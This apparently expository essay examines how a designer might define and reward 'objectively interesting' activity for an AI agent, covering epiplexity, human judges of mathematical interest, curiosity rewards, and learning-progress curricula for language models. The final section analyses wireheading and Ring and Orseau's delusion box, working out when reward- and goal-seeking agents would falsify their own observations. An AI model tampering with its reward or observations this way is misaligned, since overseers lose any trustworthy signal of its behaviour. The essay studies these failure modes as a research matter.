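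S_T(X) = |P\*| is the epiplexity, and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy.

Epiplexity is thus the length of the best model the observer can run with its available compute, and the entropy is what remains unpredictable to that observer. For coin tosses, the best model is a few lines of code that give every outcome the same probability, so the epiplexity is low and the entropy is high. For a simple repeating pattern, both are low.

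Epiplexity also deals with the warehouse case. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no reasonably fast test can tell from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that this output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. An observer without the secret starting value can learn almost nothing from it, even though an orderly process made it.

One can't search through all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method plots a network's prediction error as it trains and takes the area between this curve and its final level. The following example uses invented numbers for a network that reads bytes and starts with an error of 8 bits per byte.

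| Data | What happens to the error | Area above the final error |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | Stays at 8 | 0 bits |
| Zeros | Falls steadily to 0 over 100 bytes | 400 bits |
| Novels | Falls steadily to 2 over 10 million bytes | 30 million bits |

The novels come out on top because the network goes on finding patterns in them for a long time.

Observers with limited computing power can also find more structure in data than the program that generated it contains. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only those rules, but one that can't run them far ahead does better to learn about the shapes that emerge, some of which crawl across the grid and collide in predictable ways. Its model ends up longer than the program that generated the data.

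Ordinary epiplexity counts all the structure in the data, including what the observer already knows. By that measure, the Latin grammar would be just as interesting to the professor as to the beginner. An interest-driven agent would need the conditional version, which measures the structure that remains once the observer has some other information, such as an already trained model. Finzi and colleagues define this version but don't pursue it.

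This step also creates a problem for the older measures. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) shows that they no longer agree when the computer has auxiliary information. A designer who wanted to measure what is interesting given what the agent already knows could therefore get different answers depending on which measure she chose.

The main objection to this reading is that learnable things can be worthless. A machine could spend months studying a bureaucracy's intricate rules about which of its ten thousand forms must be attached to which, and improve every day without learning anything worthwhile. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

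### What competent judges agree on

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) suggests another way to be objective. Hume thought that beauty depends on the feelings of observers, but that some observers are better judges than others. Good judges are perceptive, practised and unprejudiced, and have made many comparisons. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, except that one notices a taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

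Mathematics is a good place to test this because mathematicians leave records of which results they think matter. In the single-author preprint *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. Gangloff used three signs that mathematicians had singled out a theorem. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files, curators had put some on one of four lists, and 1,684 had a name in the library's notes, such as Fermat's little theorem.

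Gangloff then measured features of every theorem, such as the length of its proof and of the chain of earlier results it depends on, and worked out how to weight these features to predict the choices. Separately, a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem. To score a method, Gangloff paired singled-out theorems with others from the same subfield and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the method ranked the singled-out theorem higher, so guessing would score 0.5.

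| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof compared with statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features, weighted separately for each column | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All features, one set of weights for all columns | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.822 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Separately weighted features plus language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

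When the language model was also given the proof, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes its lead on the lists to having learned which results people teach and celebrate.

The middle row matters most for objectivity. With one set of weights for everybody, the features keep 91% of their advantage over guessing on main results ((0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5)), 99% on lists and 98% on names. Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these differences were small compared with the tastes they shared.

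The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and depend on long chains of results from several subfields. This loosely resembles logical depth, since such a theorem can be stated briefly but takes many steps to prove. But the ratio of proof length to statement length performs much worse alone than the features do together, so this sort of depth can only be part of what mathematicians look for.

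Gangloff calls the agreement "intersubjective" rather than objective, because people with the same training may have learned to value the same things. It would become more objective as it extended to judges with less in common. Some of it extends to another library, Metamath's set.mm, where weights from Mathlib predicted which theorems belonged to a well-known list of a hundred. They scored 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to set.mm itself. But they scored only 0.416, worse than guessing, on set.mm results with names that don't come from a person, such as the commutative law. People seem to name some results because they are basic.

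These results also don't show that an agent could use the features to choose its work. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% by chance, and this advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. An agent deciding which version of a theorem to prove would often have to choose between similar variants.

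In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people, recruited online, to each rate ten school-competition problems or variants of them for interest, from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.72 between two halves of the human group, so the best models matched people about as well as people matched each other.

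The averages don't show some differences between people and models. People disagreed with each other in ways that most models' repeated answers didn't reproduce. The reasoning models also gave nearly the same ratings for interest as for difficulty, with a squared correlation of at least 0.9, whereas the average for individual people was 0.47. A machine that can't tell interesting from hard might pass a test on competition problems, where the two often go together, but still spend its time on hard, dull work like the bureaucracy's forms.

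Another result is more worrying for an agent that has to judge its own activity. When people rated problems that language models had written, even the best model's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.336, too weak to rule out chance in such a small trial. The models' skill at judging human-written problems didn't carry over to machine-written ones. These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the designer would have to test them separately on machine-written problems.

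She would also have to decide who is competent. The people in this experiment had studied some college mathematics, and none of the groups that Mishra and colleagues studied consisted of research mathematicians. More fundamentally, Hume's tasters were right because there was a key in the barrel. If there had been no key, their agreement would have shown only that they had similar palates. Agreement among judges is good evidence of interest if they are detecting something, but then that something is the interest, and the designer still has to say what it is.

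### What deserves attention

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which technology has solved all practical problems, and asks what would be left for people to do. He distinguishes boredom, which is a feeling, from a lack of interestingness in what people do and experience. With enough control over the brain, people could abolish boredom. Someone might then stare at a blank wall for a thousand years, fascinated, but one can still ask whether she was doing anything interesting. If she wasn't, it is because the wall doesn't deserve that much attention, whatever she feels about it.

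Susan Wolf gives worth a similar role in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She thinks a life is meaningful when the person living it is attracted to something worthy of attraction and can do something about it. One of her examples is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. If they gave him a drug that made him love rolling stones, he would be happier, but Wolf doesn't think his life would become meaningful. A doctor who saves lives but feels only tedium has worthy work without the attraction. Wolf is writing about meaning in human lives, but her account fits the demand that an agent find its activity objectively interesting, where "find" corresponds to the attraction and "objectively" to the worth.

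How much there is to learn from something doesn't determine its worth. There is a lot to learn about the rules of the bureaucracy, but none of it is worth knowing. A father watching his daughter sleep learns very little, but few people would say he should look at something more informative.

This reading is hard to apply because people disagree about worth and nobody knows how to compute it. Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a man clever enough to earn his living by solving hard mathematical problems, whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass on lawns. Rawls concludes that counting grass is the good for this man, while Wolf's view implies that something is missing from his life. A designer would have to side with Rawls or Wolf before she could say whether her agent had succeeded, and she couldn't decide between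 them by measuring the agent's activity.

A designer may want "objectively interesting" to mean worthwhile, but have to settle for something she can measure. The easiest option to measure is how much a learner can still learn from an activity. The opinion of good judges can then help catch cases where that measure rises even though the activity is worthless.

### Which repetitions count

Applying any of these readings to an agent's own activity also requires choosing how much detail to describe that activity in. A chess player makes different moves in every game but is always playing chess, so whether she is repeating herself depends on the level of detail chosen.

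Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* proposes that novelty should come at intermediate levels, where an activity is new if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover. Some repetition, such as breathing or obeying the laws of physics, is at too low a level to matter. People can't avoid it, and they need it to do anything else. Other repetition is at too high a level. A scientist who got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet message board, would not have escaped from a rut. Thinking always follows the same general procedure, but that procedure allows an immense number of different thoughts.

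He uses a conscious chess program to illustrate the danger of looking at the wrong level. As long as it sees only the games, each one is new. Once it gains access to its own code and watches the same routine repeatedly evaluate positions and sort moves, all its games start to look alike. The opposite mistake is to look too closely. An agent that counted every change of colour as new could play one level of a video game forever, as long as the pixels were a slightly different shade each time.

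The proposal excludes both mistakes but doesn't define the middle ground between them. Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he didn't need levels at all. One suggested that people don't get bored with things they do unconsciously or as a means to something else. This covers breathing, the mechanics of thought, and driving, which is complicated but which many people do every day without minding. But this exemption would be dangerous for an artificial agent. Everything a paperclip maximiser does is a means to paperclips, so none of it would count as boring.

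The economist Robin Hanson, the reader who pointed out that many people are content to keep winning in the same way, asked the more basic question of whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. Hanson wrote that people want a new car every year and a promotion every two years as signs of status, not because they expect to learn anything. Another reader replied that these people's lives probably vary more than they seem to from a distance, and that they would find a life as repetitive as a single video game level unbearable.

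Neither side offered evidence beyond examples. Hanson's doubt weakens some versions of the proposal more than others. If novelty at the middle level matters because people in general want it, the proposal depends heavily on whether they do. Yudkowsky, however, says that our feelings of boredom probably don't work quite as he describes, and that he is mainly concerned with how boredom ought to work in the long run. Someone who makes this claim about value can accept that many people are happy without much novelty, but would then need to argue that those people are missing something.

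### Whether recognising interest is enough

Even if a designer settled all this and built a machine that could perfectly identify what is interesting, the machine might not do anything interesting. The language model in Gangloff's experiment rated theorems but didn't go on to prove the ones it had rated highly.

People show the same gap. Someone can sincerely say that the history of Byzantine coinage is interesting but that she can't get interested in it. So saying that an agent "finds" its activity interesting could mean that the agent judges it to be interesting or that the agent is drawn to it.

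Philosophers have long argued about whether someone can make a judgement without being motivated by it in this way, mostly in the case of moral judgement. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it, at least to some extent. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), supports this with the example of a voter who has decided on moral grounds to vote for one party. If a friend convinces her that the other party is the right choice, and she is a good and strong-willed person, she will now want to vote for that party. Her motivation changes with her judgement, without anyone having to give her a new desire.

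Externalists hold that a judgement leads to action only when combined with a separate desire. They can explain the voter by supposing she already wanted to do whatever was right. Smith objects that this makes her care about rightness in the abstract when she ought to care about the people her vote will affect. Externalists often point to a person who knows what morality requires and doesn't care, a case David Brink in particular has defended. Depression is another problem for internalists, because a depressed person may see that her work is worthwhile and still be unable to start it. Many internalists answer that judgement motivates people only to the extent that they are rational.

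Internalism is most plausible when interest is a kind of value, because judging that something deserves attention is at least close to feeling some pull towards it. On the other readings, interest is an ordinary fact. Nobody thinks that an agent must be moved by learning that a string has a high logical depth, that it could improve its predictions by studying a bureaucracy, or that most mathematicians admire a certain theorem. A designer who defines interest in one of these ways has to add the motivation separately, whether or not internalism is true of moral judgments.

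If the designer defines "objectively interesting" as a value and internalism is true, the machine's judgements may bring some motivation with them. But she then has to build a machine that really makes value judgements. Gangloff's language model was only estimating what mathematicians would think, and someone can estimate what wine critics will enjoy without caring for wine. She also couldn't learn from internalism how to build the right sort of machine. If it reliably identified interesting things and ignored them, an internalist could say that it hadn't truly judged them interesting, or that it wasn't fully rational, and either way she would still have to make it care. Even a genuine judgement might motivate it only slightly, so a titanium-cube maximiser could feel a faint attraction to number theory and still go on making cubes.

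Yudkowsky's account implies that recognition isn't enough. A paperclip maximiser that didn't already value novelty could learn everything about human boredom and still have no reason to vary its routine.

If a separate desire is necessary, the designer also has to choose what the agent should desire. She could make it want to study things because they are interesting. It would then study beetles because they scored well, and stop if it found that they were duller than it had thought. Or she could make it want to know about beetles. This is closer to how a naturalist feels, and the agent would not need a score, but it would keep studying beetles even if they turned out not to be worth it.

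## Turning interest into a reward signal

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so the designer has to turn her definition of interest into a formula. Most of the formulas researchers have tried are meant to favor what the agent can still learn. They reward it for being surprised, reaching something new, changing its beliefs or improving its predictions. These rewards are much the same in a predictable world, but they differ once part of the world is random.

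### Three screens

Suppose an agent can watch any of three screens, each of which shows 1,000 symbols, one at a time. Every symbol is 0 or 1. The first screen shows only zeros. The second shows the results of fair coin tosses. The third shows the same block of eight random symbols 125 times.

The agent already knows about the zeros. It takes both other screens for coin tosses because it hasn't yet thought to look for a repetition. A good formula should send it to the third screen, the only one with a pattern left to find, and should stop rewarding it once it has found the pattern.

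### Paying for surprise

The simplest formula pays the agent for its mistakes. The agent keeps a model that predicts the next observation, and its reward is the prediction error. If the model gave probability p to what then happened, the reward in bits is

r = log₂(1/p)

so an event that the model thought certain pays 0, and one that it thought as likely as not pays 1. With camera images, designers usually take the squared distance between the prediction and the observation:

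r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

Here s is the agent's current observation, a is its action, f(s, a) is the model's prediction, and s′ is the agent's next observation. After each step, the agent receives its reward and trains the model on what happened, so the same event should earn a smaller reward next time. This is meant to make the agent move on to another part of the world once little reward is left in the current one.

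The zeros give no reward. At first, each of the other screens gives 1,000 bits, one for each symbol. Once the agent has discovered the repetition, a new stream that repeats a different block gives only about 8 bits, because the agent can predict everything after the first eight symbols. The coin still gives 1,000 bits, so an agent rewarded for prediction error will watch the coin forever, for 125 times the reward it could get from the pattern.

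Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that comes across a television showing static and never leaves. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, explain it by separating two kinds of uncertainty that prediction error does not distinguish. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world.

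Schmidhuber built agents with this reward in 1990. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he writes that he had optimistically assumed the model would improve wherever its error was high. He adds that this assumption fails for noise and also for patterns the model is too weak to learn, which have the same effect on the agent as noise.

Two well-known repairs change what the agent has to predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues had the agent predict a summary of the next image, and trained the summary to contain whatever helps identify the action the agent took. Leaves blowing in the background don't help with that, so the summary can omit them. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues used a neural network with random, fixed connections to turn each image into a list of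 numbers. A second network learns to predict the list, and its error is the reward. The fixed network always gives the same list for the same image, so the second network can learn the lists for familiar images, and its error mostly measures how unfamiliar an image is.

### Paying for novelty

A designer can also measure unfamiliarity directly by counting. If N(s) is the number of times that the agent has been in situation s, a common reward is

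r = 1/√N(s)

which pays 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. In a world of camera images, almost no situation occurs twice, so some designers use distance instead and pay the agent for how far an observation lies from the nearest one in its memory.

A reward based on counting depends on what the agent counts. Suppose the agent gets one point for every pattern it hasn't seen before. If it counts single symbols, it gets 2 points from the coin and 2 from the repeated block. If it counts blocks of eight, it gets 1 point from the repeated block but about 99 from the coin, because most of the coin's 125 blocks are new. If it counts blocks of forty, practically every block of coin tosses is new, however long the agent watches.

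Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that when there are more possible things than an agent can ever meet, what counts as novel depends entirely on how the designer groups them. In a small world, where an agent rewarded for novelty can visit everything many times, it ends up visiting everything equally often and keeps moving after it has stopped learning.

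### Paying for a change of mind

Information gain ignores how surprising an observation is and looks at how much it changes what the agent believes. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about the world, p(θ) for the agent's belief in it beforehand, and p(θ|D) for its belief after seeing data D. The reward is

IG = Σ p(θ|D) log₂ [p(θ|D) / p(θ)]

with the sum running over all hypotheses. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the later beliefs and the earlier ones. It is 0 if the agent's beliefs haven't moved.

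Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a screen repeating a block of eight. There are 256 such blocks, so the block on the third screen starts with a probability of 1 in 256,000. After a few repetitions the agent is practically certain of it, and its information gain is log₂ 256,000, or about 18 bits. The coin screen moves the agent from 99.9% sure that it is watching coin tosses to completely sure, a gain of about 0.001 bits. If the agent had started with no idea whether the coin was fair, it would have gained about 4 bits from the 1,000 tosses, most of them early on. Either way, the coin screen stops producing reward, which is what the designer wants.

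Applying the formula exactly takes a lot of computation, because the agent must keep a probability for every hypothesis and revise them all after each observation. Hou and colleagues note that the usual approximations are also computationally demanding and hard to scale up to camera images. Planning ahead adds to the problem, because the computation needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

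A substitute that takes less computation is to train several models separately and reward the agent according to how much their predictions differ. The predictions differ where data are scarce. On static, the models should all eventually predict the same average grey, even though that prediction is wrong for every frame.

Rewarding information gain also rewards learning facts that explain nothing. An agent that memorises a page of random digits has learned a lot about the page but understands the world no better.

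### Paying for progress

The remaining option is to reward the agent for learning progress, which in its general form is the model's error before some training minus its error afterwards. Schmidhuber moved to this idea in 1991, a year after he proposed a reward for errors, and later restated it in terms of compression. His scheme has a model, a learner, a reward and a controller.

The agent stores everything it has done and observed, and the model is a program that reproduces this history in as few bits as possible. If the model can predict something, the agent doesn't need to store it separately, so a shorter record means the agent has found more regularity. Schmidhuber argues that storing everything is realistic. He estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensations at about 100,000 bits per second, a rate comparable to that of a film with reasonable resolution.

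The learner is an algorithm that keeps looking for a better model. Whenever it finds one, the agent receives the number of bits saved:

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

where h is the history so far and C(p, h) is the number of bits that model p needs to record it. Both models must work on the same history. If the designer compared the old model's record of an hour of static with the new model's record of an hour of zeros, the agent could appear to make progress just by changing screens.

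The controller is a separate reinforcement learner that chooses actions to maximize this reward. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber describes a world of red boxes, each containing a new, easily learned pattern, and blue boxes containing noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. It can therefore predict progress in places the agent has never visited.

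On the third screen, the agent first stores all 1,000 symbols, then discovers the repetition. If the rule takes 10 bits to write down and the block takes 8, the record shrinks to 18 bits and the agent earns a reward of 982. It earns no reward from the coin, because no model shortens the coin's record.

| Reward, in bits except for the first row | Zeros | Coin | Repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|
| New blocks of eight | 1 | about 99 | 1 |
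| Prediction error before the agent discovers repetition | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prediction error on a fresh stream afterwards | 0 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Information gain | 0 | about 0 | 18 |
| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | 982 |

The size of the last reward depends on when the agent makes its discovery. Had it noticed the repetition after three blocks, it would have shortened a record of 24 symbols to 18 bits and received a reward of 6. The other 976 symbols would have added no reward, because the agent could already predict them. So Schmidhuber's formula gives a larger reward for the same discovery if the agent lets its records pile up before studying them. This is similar to, but milder than, the delusion box, a hypothetical device with which an agent rewrites its own observations.

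Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to explain beauty. He calls something subjectively beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly with what she already knows. A face close to her mental prototype needs only a few corrections, so it is beautiful to her. If B is this beauty, with fewer bits counting as more beautiful, then interestingness is how fast beauty is increasing:

I = dB/dt

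This is why Schmidhuber calls interestingness the first derivative of subjective beauty. It is the rate at which something becomes more beautiful to an observer, just as speed is the rate at which distance changes. The screen of zeros is boring because it is already about as beautiful as a screen can be and isn't becoming more so. The static is boring too, because it stays ugly. Someone who has just heard a song ten times may still find it beautiful but would rather hear another. When Schmidhuber taught himself to juggle in front of a mirror, he noticed an idiotic grin on his face each time he improved.

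Like any measure of what a learner can still learn, this one would give a very high reward for months of studying a bureaucracy's rules about its forms.

Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal learner would discover when curiosity is useful. He would build curiosity in because real machines have limited computing power and may go a long time without any other reward. Building it in assumes that a better explanation of the past always helps with the future, and he says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity can be harmful.

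### What curious agents did

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) rewarded robots for learning progress. In a simulation, a wheeled robot could make a sound at any pitch from 0 to 1. Sounds in the lowest third made a toy move at random, those in the middle third made it stop, and those in the highest third made it jump to the robot. The robot tried to predict how far away the toy would be. It divided its experience into regions, kept a separate predictor for each, and favoured the region where its errors were falling fastest. It concentrated first on the high sounds, which were the easiest because the distance was always zero. It then moved on to the middle sounds, where the distance depended on its own movements, and largely ignored the low ones. A physical robot dog on a baby's play mat progressed from undirected movements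 to biting one toy and bashing another.

This worked partly because the robots had only a few things to measure. Pathak and colleagues turned to video games, where each observation is a whole image, and used the error in predicting learned summaries of those images as the reward. Without points from the game, their agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. When they covered 40% of the image with white noise in a three-dimensional maze, the agent that predicted summaries still learned to find its goal, while an agent that predicted raw pixels struggled.

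In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues trained agents by curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Although the agents were never given the score, those using learned summaries of the screen outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. With more computing power, a curious agent reached 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. These results are partly due to the games' design, which few environments outside games share. An agent that dies usually returns to the start, which is already familiar and so earns little reward, while an agent that does well reaches something new.

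The same group then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze. Learned summaries don't prevent this. The agent's own action changes the picture, so the picture helps identify the action.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must cross several hazards to reach the first points, became the standard test of exploration. Agents with random network distillation, which also received the game's points, averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human. The same learning algorithm reached 2,497 without any curiosity reward, and only 400 with a reward for errors in predicting the next observation. After collecting all the points they reliably could, the agents with random network distillation kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping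 on and off disappearing bridges. These actions often kill the agent, so it experiences them rarely and they remain novel for a long time.

Hou and colleagues compared these rewards with learning progress. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and a second that predicts how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is

r = (expected old error) − (new error)

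measured on a logarithmic scale. On static, the old and new errors are about equal, so the reward is close to 0. Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise has a simple bell-shaped distribution, this reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that it is 0 only if the agent has learned nothing. The second network is essential to the proof. If the agent compares itself with just one earlier model, chance can make the reward negative even when it has learned something.

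In one test, Hou and colleagues had an agent drive a car in a valley and measured what share of 100 combinations of position and speed it visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The table shows five of the seven rewards they compared.

| Reward | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
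| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned summaries | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last row shows the same problem as the television. Summaries built around the agent's own actions don't protect it when one of those actions produces the noise. Learning progress was the steadiest reward, but it came only fifth of the seven without noise. Its lead with noise is also small, given that its results varied by about 15 percentage points across only five runs. It did better than these results suggest on Montezuma's Revenge, reaching a respectable score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

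### The cost of measuring progress

Learning progress is a better target than prediction error or novelty because it rises when the agent finds a useful pattern and falls to zero when the input is already known or random. Information gain does the same, but it is hard to compute for inputs as complicated as camera images. Learning progress is also hard to measure when it is small, because it is the difference between two performances.

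An agent that guesses coin tosses will always have a true success rate of 50%. If a designer measures that rate with 20 attempts before some training and 20 after, the two figures will differ by an average of 12.5 percentage points, up or down, through luck alone. On a task where the agent really improves from 50% to 60%, the average difference is about 15 points. Many methods base the reward on the absolute size of the difference, so that they also detect forgetting. Under these methods, guessing coin tosses earns nearly as much reward as real improvement. With 800 attempts before and 800 after, luck would account for only about 2 points, but the designer would need that many attempts for every task.

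In Schmidhuber's version, testing a model on the entire history takes longer as the history grows, so his working systems used only parts of it. The reward may also arrive long after the action that produced it, which makes it harder to identify which of the controller's many earlier actions was responsible.

### Progress in large language models

Several groups have recently found ways to make these estimates for language models with less computation. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model with 248 million parameters in a text world where it could use water to grow plants, plants to grow herbivores, and herbivores to grow carnivores. The model could choose from 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, for instance because there was no water, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

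Even a simplified way of measuring progress here was very expensive. Gaven and colleagues sorted the goals into five groups and tested each group 2,048 times after every 1,000 training episodes, which means more than ten test episodes for each episode of training. Their cheaper method trains a second copy of the language model to read a goal and predict the agent's chance of success. The estimated progress on goal g is

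|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C is the prediction, first from the current copy and then from an older version of it. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing one animal also changes the estimate for others. The agent then mostly practises goals in proportion to their estimated progress, with some random choices mixed in.

After 500,000 episodes, this agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. No other method did so without an expert to group the goals. On goals outside its training set, its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. An agent given an expert's groups still learned faster, because it could dismiss all the impossible goals as a group.

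Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Curator*, applied the idea to mathematics and logic puzzles. A model with 3 billion parameters, the actor, learns to solve problems. A smaller model, the curator, chooses the problems, and its reward is the actor's improvement. To estimate this cheaply, Gu and colleagues don't ask the actor for new solutions. They check whether training has made its earlier good solutions more probable and its bad ones less so:

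improvement = average of [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] × A(y)

Here y is one of the earlier solutions, π is the probability that the actor gives it, and A(y) is how much better it scored than the actor's average on that problem. Suppose the actor tried a problem four times and was right once. The right answer has an A of 0.75, and each wrong one has an A of −0.25. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and lowers the probability of each wrong one by a tenth, the estimate is (2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.25)/4, or about 0.21. If training doesn't change these probabilities, the estimate is 0.

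On one-dimensional pattern puzzles, the actor reached 36.4%, against 27.9% with the best rival method. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it reached 30.0% against 23.3%, a difference of two problems out of thirty. On another set of mathematics problems, it scored 81%, slightly worse than the 83% of an actor that practised problems at random. These are peak scores within the first 100 training steps, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The curator added about 9% to the training time.

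One rival method gives the highest scores to problems that the actor is likely to solve about half the time. A success rate near one half is a common stand-in for learning progress, since a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. But the success rate on the coin-guessing task stays at exactly one half forever, so this method would rank it among the most valuable tasks.

Progress is especially hard to see when a model never succeeds. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) start with mathematics problems that a model failed to solve in 128 attempts. A teacher model writes easier practice problems, and a student model trains on them. The teacher is rewarded for how much the student improves on some of the hard problems, so it gets no reward for problems that look novel but don't help the student improve.

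In all these systems, the model that solves the problems still learns from a reward for success, and progress determines only what it practises. The curator and the teacher come closer to Schmidhuber's controller because they are rewarded for another model's learning. But their designers chose the problems on which that learning is measured, whereas Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for learning any regularity in its history.

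The estimates also remain rough. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, describes a method that estimates progress on each task from at most seven measured success rates. If the agent hasn't practised a task lately, the method keeps the old estimate, even though practice on other tasks may have made it wrong.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out a deeper difficulty. An agent deciding what to study needs to know what it will learn, but it can measure that only after doing the work. It could train another model to predict its progress, as Gaven and colleagues did, but the correct predictions keep changing as the agent learns. Finding each one may also require a whole round of training, and when an agent learns from a large batch of examples, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

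They therefore ask what past progress reveals about future progress. Imagine an agent searching for better descriptions of some data by trying ever more complex models. Under two of their three assumptions about what data the world contains, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with every bit of complexity the agent adds without finding one. The chance depends on how recent the last breakthrough was, and its size makes little difference. This counts against the many methods that favour whatever has recently produced the largest gains. Experiments on three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trends, but the theorems measure effort in running times so long that no physical machine could reach most of them. The theorems also describe only what is likely. Some data contain a pattern that appears only after a very long stretch without a breakthrough, and an agent that judged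 its prospects by how recent its last breakthrough was would usually give up before finding it.

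## Preventing the agent from faking its own interest

An agent that receives a number for interesting activity can raise that number either by doing something more interesting or by tampering with whatever produces it. In 1954, Olds and Milner gave rats a bar that sent current to the reward centres of their brains, and the rats neglected eating to press it. Researchers call the machine equivalent wireheading. Whether an agent can wirehead its own interest depends on what it maximises.

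### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined giving an agent the means to cheat and asked whether it would. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action together with a program d, and the box runs d on whatever the world sends back:

o = d(o_world)

where o is what the agent observes. At first d changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it to show itself anything it likes. The box stands for any shortcut that a capable machine might find in reality, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out its reward.

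Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan the same way but have different utility functions. A utility function scores each possible history of actions and observations.

| Agent | What raises its score | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that comes with each observation | Yes, to show itself a reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself the goal |
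| Prediction-seeking | Each observation that it predicts correctly | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history to which it gave a low probability in advance | Not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box brings at least P × 1. Not using it brings r if the box exists and, on the most generous assumption, the full 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore uses the box once

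P > P × r + (1 − P), which means P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. If r is 0.9, it is about 0.91, so an agent that is already doing well has to be surer that the box exists. But any agent that expects less than perfect reward has a threshold below 1, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become sure enough to switch. An agent may also switch below this threshold. For example, if it expects 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and nothing from trying to program a missing box, it switches as soon as P passes 0.5.

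The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to cheat. Its score halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the real goal is ten steps away and three false observations would simulate it, honest work scores 1/1024 and using the box has an expected score of P/8, so the agent cheats once P exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict a blank screen without the mistakes it makes in a complicated world.

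If an interest-driven agent receives its interest as a number among its observations, then like the reward-seeking agent, it could set that number to the maximum, no matter how well the designer had defined interest.

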